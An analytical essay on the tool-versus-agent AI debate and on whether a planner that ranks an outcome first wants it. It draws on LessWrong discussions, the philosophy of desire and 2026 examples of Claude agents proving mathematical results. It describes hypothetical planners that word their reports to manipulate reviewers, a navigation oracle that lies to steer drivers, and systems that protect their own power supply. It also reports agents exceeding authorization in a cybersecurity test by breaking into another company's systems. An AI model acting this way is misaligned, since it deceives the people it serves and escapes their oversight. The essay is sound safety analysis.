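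Veedrac uses "optimality" to mean how close an answer comes to the best possible one. Veedrac thinks the danger comes from very good answers to general problems, and that agents appear in those answers because they are effective tools. Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could suggest calling a different model. If the owner asked only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model might help invent self-replicating machines, which would be excellent factories but could also kill everyone.

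A commenter objected that most highly optimized outputs are harmless, such as an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood, which is just a number on paper. Veedrac agreed that the number is harmless, because so few outputs are possible, but would not call the shortest program that gets the measurement made harmless.

The second ending requires a lot to go right for the programs, and a story can't show how likely that is. The first ending requires much less. If someone asks a system for the best way to do something and doesn't limit the kind of answer, the system can return a program that acts, even if the system itself has never acted.

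### Can people read the plan and refuse it?

Karnofsky's tool leaves the decision to its users. They could go through the 50 successful plans, throw out the 40 that take other people's resources and choose from the remaining 10. In 2012, a commenter on *Tools versus agents* complained that Armstrong had assumed long chains of reasoning that nobody could follow. The commenter wrote that many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read, and that if a planner became too fast or complex to monitor, people could use a weaker AI to watch it. Another commenter answered that most of the methods then available were already fairly opaque, even those used to sort spam.

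A commenter on the Ngo and Yudkowsky conversations suggested using only solutions that people can verify or test. For example, people could test a design for molecular machines in simulations and sealed environments, even if they couldn't have invented it. The AI would need to know physics and chemistry but hardly anything about people, which would limit what it could do if it went wrong.

Inspection has to be very reliable when most of the successful plans are harmful. Suppose the reviewers catch 36 of the 40 harmful plans and pass all 10 harmless ones. Then 4 of the 14 plans they approve, or 29 percent, are harmful, compared with 20 percent of the original thousand. Their task is even harder if the planner worded its report to win approval. Tests help most where the harm would show up during the test. A test in a sealed room may show that a machine does its job but reveal little about what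 it would do to the world outside.

Reviewers can prevent a disaster without foreseeing it. Veedrac's owner never imagined programs taking over the other computers, but refused the script because it would run code that nobody had yet seen. A rule against any plan with open-ended steps would stop many dangerous plans that no reviewer fully understands.

Such a rule would also remove steps that make hard plans work. Soares's company plan succeeds because it tells the founder how to deal with rivals that nobody has foreseen. Without those instructions, the plan is safer but much more likely to fail. Users of a tool can always choose the safer plan despite that risk, which is an advantage over an agent that acts before anyone reads its plan. Yudkowsky doubted whether the plans that such a rule allows would be powerful enough for the tasks he had in mind, such as preventing everyone else from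 building a dangerous AI.

### Does the danger depend on where plans come from?

Quintin Pope, who studies how neural networks learn, objected that nobody draws plans at random from everything that could be written, in an exchange with Bensinger in the LessWrong comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Pope argued that one can describe any way of generating plans as random sampling with some set of odds, so the description proves nothing until somebody specifies the odds. He said anyone predicting disaster would have to show how those odds differ from the odds in human learning. He also pointed out that human plans don't look random, which is evidence against the idea that search processes tend to produce random-looking plans.

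Under another copy of the post, a commenter used a historical example to make a similar point. A hunter-gatherer told about airlines might have thought nobody could organize so much research and labor without enslaving or killing large numbers of people. Yet people built airlines, and life mostly got better. Bensinger replied that those planners were human and had human values, so their record is weak evidence about planners without such values.

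Suppose a planner trained on human examples considers only 40 plans that take other people's resources and 960 that don't. At the table's success rates, 8 of the first kind and 12 of the second reach the target. The harmful share of successful plans falls from 80 percent to 40 percent. This supports Pope's objection, since a better source of plans can halve that share without changing the task. But selecting for success still raises the harmful share tenfold, from 4 percent of the plans considered to 40 percent of those that succeed, and the planner now finds 20 successful plans instead of 50.

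A more direct remedy is to ask the AI to predict how a human would do the task, and follow that plan. The commenter who proposed this noted that the plans people would use are a very different set from all the plans that would work. MIRI's post had already argued that a system can predict humans without resembling them, just as a weather model doesn't have to be a cloud. That answers the claim that an imitator must be like a person, but it doesn't show that an accurate prediction of a human plan would be dangerous. However, if no human could devise a plan that works, an accurate prediction will probably be a plan that fails. Asking what people would do with a thousand more years to think might produce a plan that works, but nobody has examples to check that prediction against.

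### Stopping at good enough

A planner could also stop at the first acceptable plan instead of looking for the best one, which avoids some extreme results. If the goal is 1,000 paperclips, for example, a plan that yields a billion counts as no better than one that yields 1,000.

In the invented example, however, the planner already works this way. It gives no credit for exceeding the target, and 80 percent of the plans that reach the target take resources from others. If the planner tried plans in random order and stopped at the first one that reached the target, it would have an 80 percent chance of choosing a harmful plan.

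Lowering the target helps. Suppose an easier version of the task lets 160 of the 200 harmful plans succeed, along with 400 of the other 800. The harmful share of successful plans is then 160 out of 560, or about 29 percent. Accepting a "good enough" result is therefore a safeguard to the extent that people settle for an easier task, but it offers little protection when even the least they will accept is beyond their own abilities.

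### Is a plan on paper harmless?

A plan does nothing unless somebody carries it out, however many people it would then kill. So the argument that a plan can be dangerous even if the planner wants nothing can show only that carrying out the plan would cause harm.

People usually ask for plans because they mean to use them, and a plan may work partly because of a harmful step. Some people will also let a computer carry out plans that nobody has read. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* noted that hobbyists had already connected GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to a computer's command line, and predicted that somebody would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button.

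But it matters that the planner won't try to get its plan carried out. Veedrac conceded that leaving the script alone would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the owner to run it. The model in the story does nothing when the owner turns its script down. An agent that wanted the paperclips might describe the script more attractively next time, or look for somebody else to run it. Ngo had this difference in mind when he objected to Bensinger's claim that it is a misconception to blame the danger on agents. "I'm worried about agents which try to achieve goals," he wrote, calling that the core of the problem.

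### What the argument implies about wanting

A planner can be dangerous without wanting anything if it has candidate plans for a target that is hard to reach, and harmful plans tend to reach that target more often than harmless ones. This argument about plans doesn't rely on the two weakest premises of the identity argument, that a ranking is a preference and that whatever acts on a preference pursues a goal.

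For the same reason, the argument can't show that a planner does want something. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a planner could become dangerous without starting to care about anything. He still called planning consequentialist, but he applied the word to the work, not to the system doing it. Ngo similarly distinguished reasoning about how to reach a goal from using that reasoning to choose actions that reach it. A dangerous plan is therefore poor evidence that its planner wants anything. A program that checked the 1,000 plans, printed the 50 successful ones and then deleted itself would still have produced the same 40 harmful plans.

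## Does solving hard problems require acting along the way?

A program that only checks a list of plans never acts on the world, but someone has to give it the list. Nobody has such a list for a really hard problem, and finding even one promising plan may take research.

Critics of tool AI have made two claims. One is that hard planning is partly acting, because the planner has to choose what to compute, has to write and run programs, and may have to do experiments. The other is that a finished planner becomes an agent as soon as somebody adds a loop that carries out its plans and asks it for new ones. Either claim could be true without the other. A planner might have to run experiments but stop once it had reported a plan, and a few lines of code could turn a planner that never acted into an agent.

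### The Rubik's Cube argument

Karnofsky had imagined creating the prediction function by copying the human method of prediction onto better hardware. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky objected that people don't solve their hardest problems by that method alone. His example was the Rubik's Cube, where it is easy to predict exactly where a series of turns leads but hard to find a short series that solves the puzzle. By Yudkowsky's account, researchers took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to come up with a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Even then, nobody could compute the shortest solution for every position.

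Trying every option, as Karnofsky's loop does, would take far too long. A player can turn any of the cube's six faces a quarter turn either way or a half turn, which gives 18 choices for each move and 18²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵, possible sequences of 20 moves. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about 400 million years to try them all for one scrambled cube.

Yudkowsky argued that a human brain running faster wouldn't find these solutions either. People found them by studying the deep structure of the puzzle and writing a program that used a better method than their own. He concluded that a planning oracle would have to do original computer science research and write code to beat the best human solutions. He noted that people had managed this without modifying themselves, but he still considered it "a capability to respect."

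Some readers thought this standard was too high. One pointed out that Google Maps, the example that started the discussion, does nothing of the kind, so the argument applies only to far more powerful planners. Another saw a large gap between a planner powerful enough to be interesting and one that is superhuman in Yudkowsky's sense. This second reader added that automated theorem provers had already found results that people hadn't, and that something similar might work on the Cube without humanlike research. The reader admitted that this was not a devastating objection when it came to general intelligence.

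The finished Cube program can plan a solution for any scrambled cube without doing research, because people did the research and put the method into the program. Yudkowsky's argument applies when nobody has done that research, which would often be the case for a machine that takes on problems of every kind. Even then, the example shows only that the planner must write and run programs, and a program that explores cube positions has hardly any effect outside the computer it runs on.

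### The math oracle

A commenter under *Tools versus agents* proposed a "math oracle", a planner that can act freely inside a computer but has almost no information about the world outside. It receives a set of axioms and a target statement, and must return a proof, a disproof or perhaps a proof that the axioms can't settle it. It has its own source code and a virtual computer on which it can design and run any program. Its utility is 1/T, where T is the number of computing cycles it takes to produce a correct answer, so the design favors faster methods, including improved versions of the oracle itself. After each problem, the machine returns to its initial state.

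The commenter considered this provably safe. Axioms and a description of an ideal computer would fit many very different worlds, so even AIXI couldn't work out from them what the real world is like. The reset keeps the oracle from collecting clues over several runs. Nobody has to specify human values, because people can already state exactly what counts as a proof.

Another reader replied that the oracle's ignorance also limits its usefulness, because abstract mathematics wouldn't change the world. That reader thought the machine would become far more useful if people gave it some physics, and potentially very dangerous if they gave it enough specific knowledge about the earth and humans. The proposer thought mathematics could be immensely useful by itself, but saw the oracle mainly as a safe way to study how a superintelligence behaves.

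Readers also disagreed about what to call it. One thought it sounded like a tool, because it maximizes nothing until someone gives it a problem, and then only for that problem. The proposer agreed but said it was also an agent, in the sense that it has a utility function and programmers could build it on a decision theory.

Both descriptions fit. During a run, the oracle is pursuing an answer, as A* search does, but it isn't pursuing anything people might do with the proof. If hard problems require only acting of this kind, a powerful planner must pursue the completion of its own calculation, but we can't conclude that it pursues the outcome its plan describes.

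The design does assume an ideal computer. Real computers have network connections and run other programs on the same hardware, so a system searching for ways to save time on one computer might find ways to use others.

### Choosing what to compute and what to learn from

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that acting makes a system better at thinking, even on tasks that seem purely intellectual. Gwern counts a neural network as acting when it chooses which parts of its input to process most, or how long to work on a difficult case. A training algorithm acts when it picks which examples to learn from next or requests new ones, and other algorithms act when they choose the design of the network itself. A system can also act by running experiments in the outside world. Gwern expects systems that learn to make these choices well to outperform systems that can't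 make them.

A system that can choose its examples can need far fewer of them. For one toy problem, Gwern reports that the number needed to reach an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a system has to find the melting point to within one degree. If it receives the results of tests at random temperatures, it will need on the order of 1,000 tests. If it can choose each temperature, it can start at 500 degrees, then test 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

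Some useful data hardly exist until a system acts. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm that has to grip an object, which takes a long sequence of finely adjusted movements. A collection of random movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a planner limited to that collection would have nothing to learn from. A system that can try its best guess, learn from the result and try again will improve. The Go-playing program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the records didn't contain.

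Gwern adds that a tool trained on expert behavior may be unsafe because it is "dumb as soon as it goes outside of routine use." Experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so records of their behavior don't show what happens after one.

These examples involve very different kinds of action, though. AlphaGo's practice moves affected only a simulated board. In the melting-point example, real material has to be heated, but a person could do that. The planner could suggest 500 degrees, wait for the result and then suggest the next temperature, much as Karnofsky had proposed that a tool could recommend gathering more data. The saving comes from choosing the tests, so it is just as large when people carry them out.

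It does lose speed. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

In this formula, h is the share of the original time taken by people, and s is how many times faster everything else becomes. If a person takes half the time needed to reach a trading decision and a program takes the other half, making the program 100 times faster makes the whole process only 1.98 times faster. No matter how fast the program becomes, the process can't be more than twice as fast unless the person also speeds up.

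People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess," where human players work with chess programs, people at first chose most of the moves. As the programs improved, people mostly picked among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose only to communicate, in which case it performs as well as a tool, and it can do better where other actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and it doesn't show how large the advantage is. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build and may need much more computation to train.

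This proof is a problem for the view that computing a plan is already pursuing its goal. It treats a tool as a special case of an agent, one that doesn't carry out its plan. If computing a plan were no different from acting on it, the agent would have no advantage over the tool.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Carlsmith (2021), agreed with part of Gwern's case. Carlsmith thought that a sophisticated system might predict events better if it could plan what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. But he warned against assuming that a task requires an ability just because people use that ability to do it, and he considered the track record of such claims quite poor. For example, it was unclear whether the language models of the time did any high-level planning, though one might have expected writing complex code to require it. Self-driving cars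 also managed without much big-picture understanding of what was going on around them.

### One added loop

In their 2011 conversation, Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether it would be rather trivial to turn the Google Maps AGI into an agent by adding a main loop, a "master function" that used the predictor to maximize a utility function. Karnofsky answered that it probably would be, though not definitely. He said a loop that could only send packets of data might not accomplish as much as an able-bodied human with plenty of money. He thought the argument that a sufficiently intelligent program would overpower people anyway was probably correct, but not certain.

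Tallinn also asked about having the tool suggest improvements to its own code. Karnofsky thought that a tool might be able to invent superweapons and cure every disease without being able to improve its own prediction function. He reasoned that the human prediction function had come from millions of years of trial and error in the real world, a method the tool would lack. Karnofsky therefore accepted that calculating from a fixed data set might not be enough for at least one hard problem.

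Suppose three programs run the same search over three routes to the airport, the tunnel, the river road and the bridge, and all pick the tunnel as the quickest, but the tunnel then closes.

| What the program does after its search | What happens when the tunnel closes |
|---|---|
| Displays the route and stops | Nothing, unless the driver asks again |
| Drives the route exactly as planned | The car gets no farther than the barrier |
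| Drives, watches the road and searches again until it arrives | The car turns around and takes the river road |

Karnofsky's definition would count both programs that drive as agents, because both carry out the best action they found. But only the program with the loop changes course when something blocks it. Executing a plan rather than only reporting it is therefore not enough for pursuit, at least when the plan doesn't include instructions for coping with obstacles.

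Changing one part of the program at a time shows that the loop adds something the search lacks. If we make the search worse but keep the loop, the car takes slower routes but still turns around at the barrier. Without the loop, the car stays where it is, even with an excellent search. The search determines how good the car's route is, and the loop makes the car try again. A critic could object that the search does all the difficult work, so it must already contain whatever makes the looping program an agent. But the loop can be short and easy to write and still add something that the search didn't contain.

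If a tool is easy to convert into an agent, that is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes that tools will keep people safe. One reader of Karnofsky's critique argued that people who have the technology for a tool AGI will also have the technology for an agent, and will want agents as much as they do now. The tool's safety would then depend on everyone with a copy choosing not to turn it into an agent.

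In 2014, in *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong returned to his argument that a tool's best plans would tend to free the tool to act. A commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not turn itself into an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't keep it from suggesting a plan that turns it into an agent. Others thought people would turn tools into agents without any such advice. One called the progression from question-answerer to tool to agent natural in automation. Another asked how anybody would prevent it when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time."

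### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith's definition of "agentic planning" includes carrying out plans as well as making them, and the system must use a model of the world to do this for the sake of some objective. AlphaGo and various self-driving cars qualify, but thermostats and bottle caps don't. A language model that writes an excellent business plan just because somebody asked for one doesn't qualify either. It would have to produce the plan in order to select outputs that promote an objective of its own.

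Carlsmith says explicitly that a system that can only answer questions can meet the definition, and that its plans may concern only how to distribute its own computing effort. A navigation program that gives a false time for the scenic road to get the driver onto the motorway would qualify, because it chooses its answer to make the journey shorter. A program that reports the true times would not, even if it used the same route search. The math oracle would qualify during a run, since it plans and carries out the steps that lead to a proof.

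Carlsmith also allows for agents made of parts that aren't agents. His example is a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning. One system generates plans and another predicts their effect on earnings. Another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and another divides the plan into tasks for further systems. None of these systems needs to be trying to raise earnings, but together they plan and act toward that objective. People could do some of the steps, such as approving plans, but Carlsmith expects pressure to automate those steps too, because slower humans would hold up the rest.

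### How AI systems found recent mathematical results

Mathematics should be a good test of whether solving hard problems requires acting, because a proof is only text, and a system could in principle think for a while and then write it down. But developers have mostly not run their systems this way in the major results of 2026.

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described how an unreleased version of Claude had made progress related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for how prime numbers are distributed lie on a certain line. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6 percent of these zeros do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent.

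Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model with their own tasks. They ran 2,400 shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. They tested ideas numerically against known zeros and checked one another's proofs. Claude also had subagents download 54 papers to check whether anyone had already proved the result. If a person had spent one minute approving each shell command, the approvals alone would have taken 40 hours, longer than the day and a half of work.

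Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is an annotated transcript of one subagent from that run. The subagent worked for about three and a half hours and made 53 tool calls, 48 of them shell commands, without using the web. The Claude session that launched it had suggested measuring a quantity that might limit how many zeros lie off the line. About 50 minutes in, before running any computation, the subagent wrote an argument that this quantity was zero in every range it could compute, so there was nothing to measure. It then built and tested programs for studying the underlying mathematical object. Later, after about 37 minutes with almost no visible activity, it wrote an argument that at least half the zeros lie on the line.

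The subagent tested this argument numerically and got 0.766, 0.762 and 0.757, where it had predicted 0.750. It also listed ways the argument might be wrong, starting with the possibility that the result was too strong to be new. Follow-up work the next morning raised the figure from one half to two thirds.

This is mixed evidence for the claim that hard thinking requires acting. The subagent ruled out the suggested approach without computing anything, and the main argument appeared after a long silence, not right after an experiment. But an extra column of results in one of its early scripts already contained half of the idea behind the theorem. The transcript leaves out the model's private reasoning, so we can't tell how much the programs contributed to the final argument. Giving the same model the same problem without tools would be a better test.

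The run also shows that persistence can come from more than one source. The subagent switched approaches by itself when the suggested one failed. But after the 650 failed ideas, the instruction to try again came from Sumner, whose other messages mostly amounted to "keep going."

Some mathematical tasks require action. Also in August, a team at Anthropic set Claude agents to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents worked in parallel and largely on their own for eleven days, writing statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. The only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the goal. A Lean proof is a program, so the agents had to write code whether or not experiments would have helped them think.

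In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge steered the work toward a setting where two ideas might combine, and Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end, according to the letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The proof has roughly 17 million lines of Lean code (*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), which is far too long for a model to have produced as a single answer.

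The agents in these projects were much less isolated than the math oracle. Claude had learned from human writing, and in the August run on the zeta function its subagents could download papers from the internet. Developers used a system that knew about people because it was their most capable system, though mathematics didn't require that knowledge.

Giving such systems the ability to act also has risks. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had gone far beyond what their developer had authorized, including by breaking into another company's systems. These agents could already run commands on computers, so the incident is evidence of what agents may do to complete a task, but not of whether a planner without that ability would acquire it.

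### Did tools or agents win?

West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked whether the eleven years since Karnofsky's critique had settled his prediction that tools ought to be the default picture of how AGI would work. One person credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was ultimately being proved right, because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than supporters of tool AI expected but was also "extremely non-agentic." This person would have expected so much general ability to require agency.

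The chatbots of 2023 could answer questions on almost any subject, and most of them did nothing between one question and the next. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim that hard thinking requires acting. But these chatbots were far from solving the hardest problems, and the evidence can't show whether they could have kept improving without being able to act.

Opinion about agents changed quickly after that. Wiblin, a podcast host, said in 2026 that the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession." Wiblin wasn't entirely convinced, and pointed out that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. By late 2026, agents were routinely doing software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

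Karnofsky was therefore wrong about the default, at least for the most demanding work. But developers' preference for agents doesn't show whether a tool is possible. Gwern had predicted that preference on economic grounds, arguing that people want to be at their destination and that good directions are only a substitute.

The way people build agents also bears on Tallinn's question. Developers often put a language model inside a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step, runs the command it writes and gives it the result. One participant in a later discussion expected most agency in deployed systems to come from such programs, which prompt the model to plan, criticize, act and summarize, rather than from the model itself. To the extent that is true, developers have been adding the loop Tallinn described, which they wouldn't need to do if the model were already carrying out the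 plans it writes.

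## What separates judging an outcome best from wanting it?

Suppose a defence lawyer prepares for a trial by working out how the prosecution could win. She decides which witness the prosecutor should call first, which document would hurt her client most, and what the prosecutor should do if the judge excludes it. Her plan may be better than the prosecutor's. She has searched for the best way to get a conviction even though she wants an acquittal.

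A chess commentator names the best move for whichever side is to play. If the player makes a different move, she searches again from the new position. She replans throughout the game but may not care who wins. A travel agent goes further, because he books the hotel he ranked first and finds another if it is full. He does pursue the client's holiday, though probably for his fee.

A critic of tool AI can point out that all three people want something. The lawyer wants to win, the commentator wants to be right, and neither would have planned without some such motive. The cases still show that a planner can rank an outcome first without wanting that outcome, though they don't prove that something with no wants could plan. This contradicts the identity argument, which relies on using "preference" in two senses.

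### Desire and direction of fit

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from the usual effects of desire. If Nora desires tea, she will typically make some. She will also typically find the thought of tea pleasant and keep thinking about it, and tea will seem to her a good idea. The most widely held theory treats only the effect on action as essential. It says that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Someone can have this disposition without acting on it, such as a person who craves a mango but isn't willing to go shopping.

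Michael Smith, a leading defender of this theory, explains it in terms of direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit our desires. In his account, which Bromwich (2009) quotes in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, the two differ in what happens when a person perceives that something isn't so. Suppose Nora looks into her cup and finds it empty. A belief that there was tea in it will tend to disappear, but a desire that there be tea in it will tend to endure, "disposing the subject in that state to bring it about that p", where p is that there is tea in the cup.

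By this standard, a planner's verdict about which route is best is like a belief, because the program stops ranking the tunnel first when the map data show a jam there. The objective behind the verdict is harder to classify. An instruction to minimize travel time endures even when every road is slow, as a desire would. But on a phone it disposes the program only to compare routes, so it meets only half of Smith's description of desire. In a self-driving car, the same instruction also meets the other half, because it leads the car to turn around and take a faster route.

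Some philosophers think that a disposition to act isn't enough for desire. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The thought makes him so nervous that he serves that way, though he has no desire to double-fault. In Ruth Millikan and David Papineau's version of the theory, a desire is a state whose function is to produce action. The player's belief doesn't qualify, because its function isn't to cause double faults. This version also distinguishes the two route planners. The tunnel's score on the phone has the function of informing a driver, while in the car its function is to steer. The same calculation could therefore be part of a desire in the car but not on the phone.

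### Is judging something good a way of wanting it?

An older theory, perhaps held by Socrates, would support the identity argument more strongly. On this theory, to desire something is just to believe that it is good, so judging and wanting are the same state.

The usual counterexample is weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a smoker who concludes that he ought to quit but decides to keep smoking. Smith used depression instead, which he thought could remove a person's motivation while leaving their judgement of what is worth doing intact. Bromwich objected that he had asserted this without showing it. Many studies find that depression also distorts thinking, so depressed people may no longer fully hold their old judgements, even if they report that they do. In her view, every belief can motivate action without a separate desire.

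Even if she is right, a planner wouldn't want the outcome it ranks first, because on her account a belief disposes people to act as if it were true, which is different from making it true. Her example is a researcher who believes that flatback turtles are endangered. We expect the researcher to agree when a colleague mentions it and to be surprised by an article that denies it. Similarly, someone who believes that the tunnel is the quickest way to the airport will recommend it when asked, even if they don't plan to fly.

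Bromwich thinks that believing an act to be right disposes a person to do it. But a planner's verdict isn't a belief of that kind. The lawyer judges one plan best for getting a conviction without judging a conviction good. Even if judging something good were a way of wanting it, the planner would want its objective in that way only if it held the objective as its own standard of what is good, and it can apply a standard that somebody typed in without doing so.

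On two other theories of desire, watching what a system does can't prove that it wants nothing. Galen Strawson ties desire to pleasure and displeasure, and argues that a creature with these feelings and no disposition to act could still have desires. Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire tea is to use representations of tea to drive reward-based learning, which a creature could do even if it could neither move nor feel. But neither theory implies that ranking outcomes is enough for desire. A route program that compares three numbers to find the smallest shows no sign of pleasure in the result and learns nothing from it.

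### Intention as commitment

Wanting something doesn't settle what a person will do. Someone can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but they can't rationally intend to do both. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that wanting and intending differ in this way because intentions are parts of larger plans that coordinate what people do over time, and a plan that nobody could carry out as a whole would coordinate badly.

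A planner can produce plans for incompatible goals without making a mistake. For example, a program can print the plaintiff's best strategy and then the defendant's, although no single person could sensibly intend to win the case for both sides.

Intentions also last. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) quotes Bratman: "My intention resists reconsideration." A person who intends to go somewhere this afternoon normally treats the question as settled. New information can reopen it, though some people reconsider after a small surprise and others only after something as drastic as an earthquake. Bratman's reasons for not reconsidering are mostly practical. Reconsidering takes time and mental effort, and it may upset other plans built around the first one. Acting on an intention also tends to bring its goal closer, which makes continuing more sensible than it was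 at the start.

Much of this applies to slow thinkers, and a fast machine might need little of it. A self-driving car could recompute its route every second and abandon a tunnel at the first sign of a jam. It would have almost no attachment to any route, but it would still be trying to reach the airport, because it keeps the same destination. Pursuing a goal therefore requires the goal to persist, even if the plan changes often.

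The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned this idea into logic. Their paper, Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment*, specifies how committed an agent is to a goal by stating when the agent may drop it. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly revised definition. An agent x has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, when three things are true:

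1. x believes that p is not yet true.
2. x has the goal that p will be true at some point.
3. x keeps that goal until it believes that p is true, or that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

In symbols, with ◇ for "at some point" and □ for "from now on":

PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL[BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q)] GOAL(x, ◇p)

For a self-driving taxi, p might be that the passenger is at the airport, and q that the passenger still wants to go. The taxi gives up the goal when it arrives, when it concludes that no road will get it there, or when the passenger cancels. The program on the phone stops as soon as it has displayed a route, even though none of these three things has happened, so by this definition it never had a persistent goal of getting anyone to the airport.

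Trying is a little broader than intending. Bratman imagined a person playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but trying for both improves the chance of hitting one. The strategy is reasonable, but Bratman concluded that the player can't intend to hit each target, because those intentions would be inconsistent with what the player knows. A system could likewise pursue a goal without everything that intention involves in a person.

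### Dennett's intentional stance

On all these accounts, wanting consists of something in the agent, whether a disposition, a commitment or a feeling. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked instead how well we can predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. He held that if this works reliably over a wide range of behavior, the system has those beliefs and desires in the fullest sense.

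Dennett allowed people to take this stance even toward a thermostat. They can say that it closes a switch because it "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees and "perceives" that the room is colder. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett added the condition that attributing a want must unite facts that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal looks for food in many ways, set off by many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviors, but saying that the animal wants food does unite them. A thermostat has one response to one condition, and a description of the switch covers it.

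The intentional stance does give a planner a goal, though a modest one. We can predict what the chess commentator will say on every turn if we assume that she wants to name the best move, but on only half the turns if we assume that she wants White to win. Similarly, the goal that best predicts a route planner's behavior concerns what the planner displays.

A weakness of the method is that two systems can behave identically in every case seen so far and differ in the next one. Two programs might print the same routes for a year, but if somebody then connected each one to a car, only one might drive off. To predict which one, we would need to know something about how they work inside.

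### Four tests

These accounts suggest four questions to ask about a system and a particular goal:

1. Does it act on its ranking, doing things because they are likely to bring about the outcome it ranks first?
2. Does it keep the goal after it has answered the question?
3. Does it try again when something blocks it?
4. Does it protect its ability to succeed?

The first comes from Smith's account of desire and the second from Bratman's account of intention. The third follows Elizabeth Anscombe's remark, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the "primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." The fourth goes beyond ordinary wanting, since a baby can want milk without taking steps to secure the supply. The list includes the fourth because a machine that guards its own sensors, computers and power supply would be much harder to stop.

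In the table, the goal is always the outcome that the plan describes, such as a passenger's arrival at the airport.

| System | Acts on its ranking | Keeps the goal | Tries again when blocked | Protects its ability to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner that answers once | No | No | No | No |
| Navigation app that reroutes until arrival | No | Yes | Only by giving new directions | No |
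| Planning oracle that describes the best plan | No | No | No | No |
| Planning oracle that words its report to steer the reader | Yes | No | No | Possibly, through the report |
| Car that drives a fixed route | Yes | No | No | No |
| Car that searches again until it arrives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| General planner that carries out and revises its plans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its options include this |

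The tests give the same result for the simplest planner and for the most general agent, but they conflict on nearly everything in between. The navigation app keeps the destination for the whole trip and finds a new route after every missed turn. But it does this the way the commentator finds a new move, and it does nothing to restart the trip if the driver parks and goes for a walk. By contrast, the oracle that words its report to steer the reader may give a false time to get the driver onto the motorway, but it doesn't try again if the driver takes the scenic road anyway. Most people would find the manipulative oracle more alarming than the app, although the app is more persistent, so a single score for how much a system "wants" something would hide the difference between manipulation and persistence.

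The result also depends on which goal we ask about. If the goal is only to finish its own calculation, a planning oracle may pass the first three tests while it searches. It would pass the fourth if it acquired more computers, as Bostrom feared it might.

A more serious difficulty is that a planning oracle might fail the tests only because it has no way to act, just as a prisoner in a locked cell may do nothing all day even though he wants to get out. Since desire is a disposition, we have to ask what the system would do if it had the means. The prisoner would leave if his cell were unlocked, but the simple route planner would do nothing even if it were connected to a car's motors, because no line of its code uses them. That program is short enough that anyone can check this by reading it. Nobody can tell from the code of a large trained system what it would do, so people would have to give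 it the means to act or study its internal workings to find out.

### Soares's argument about long tasks

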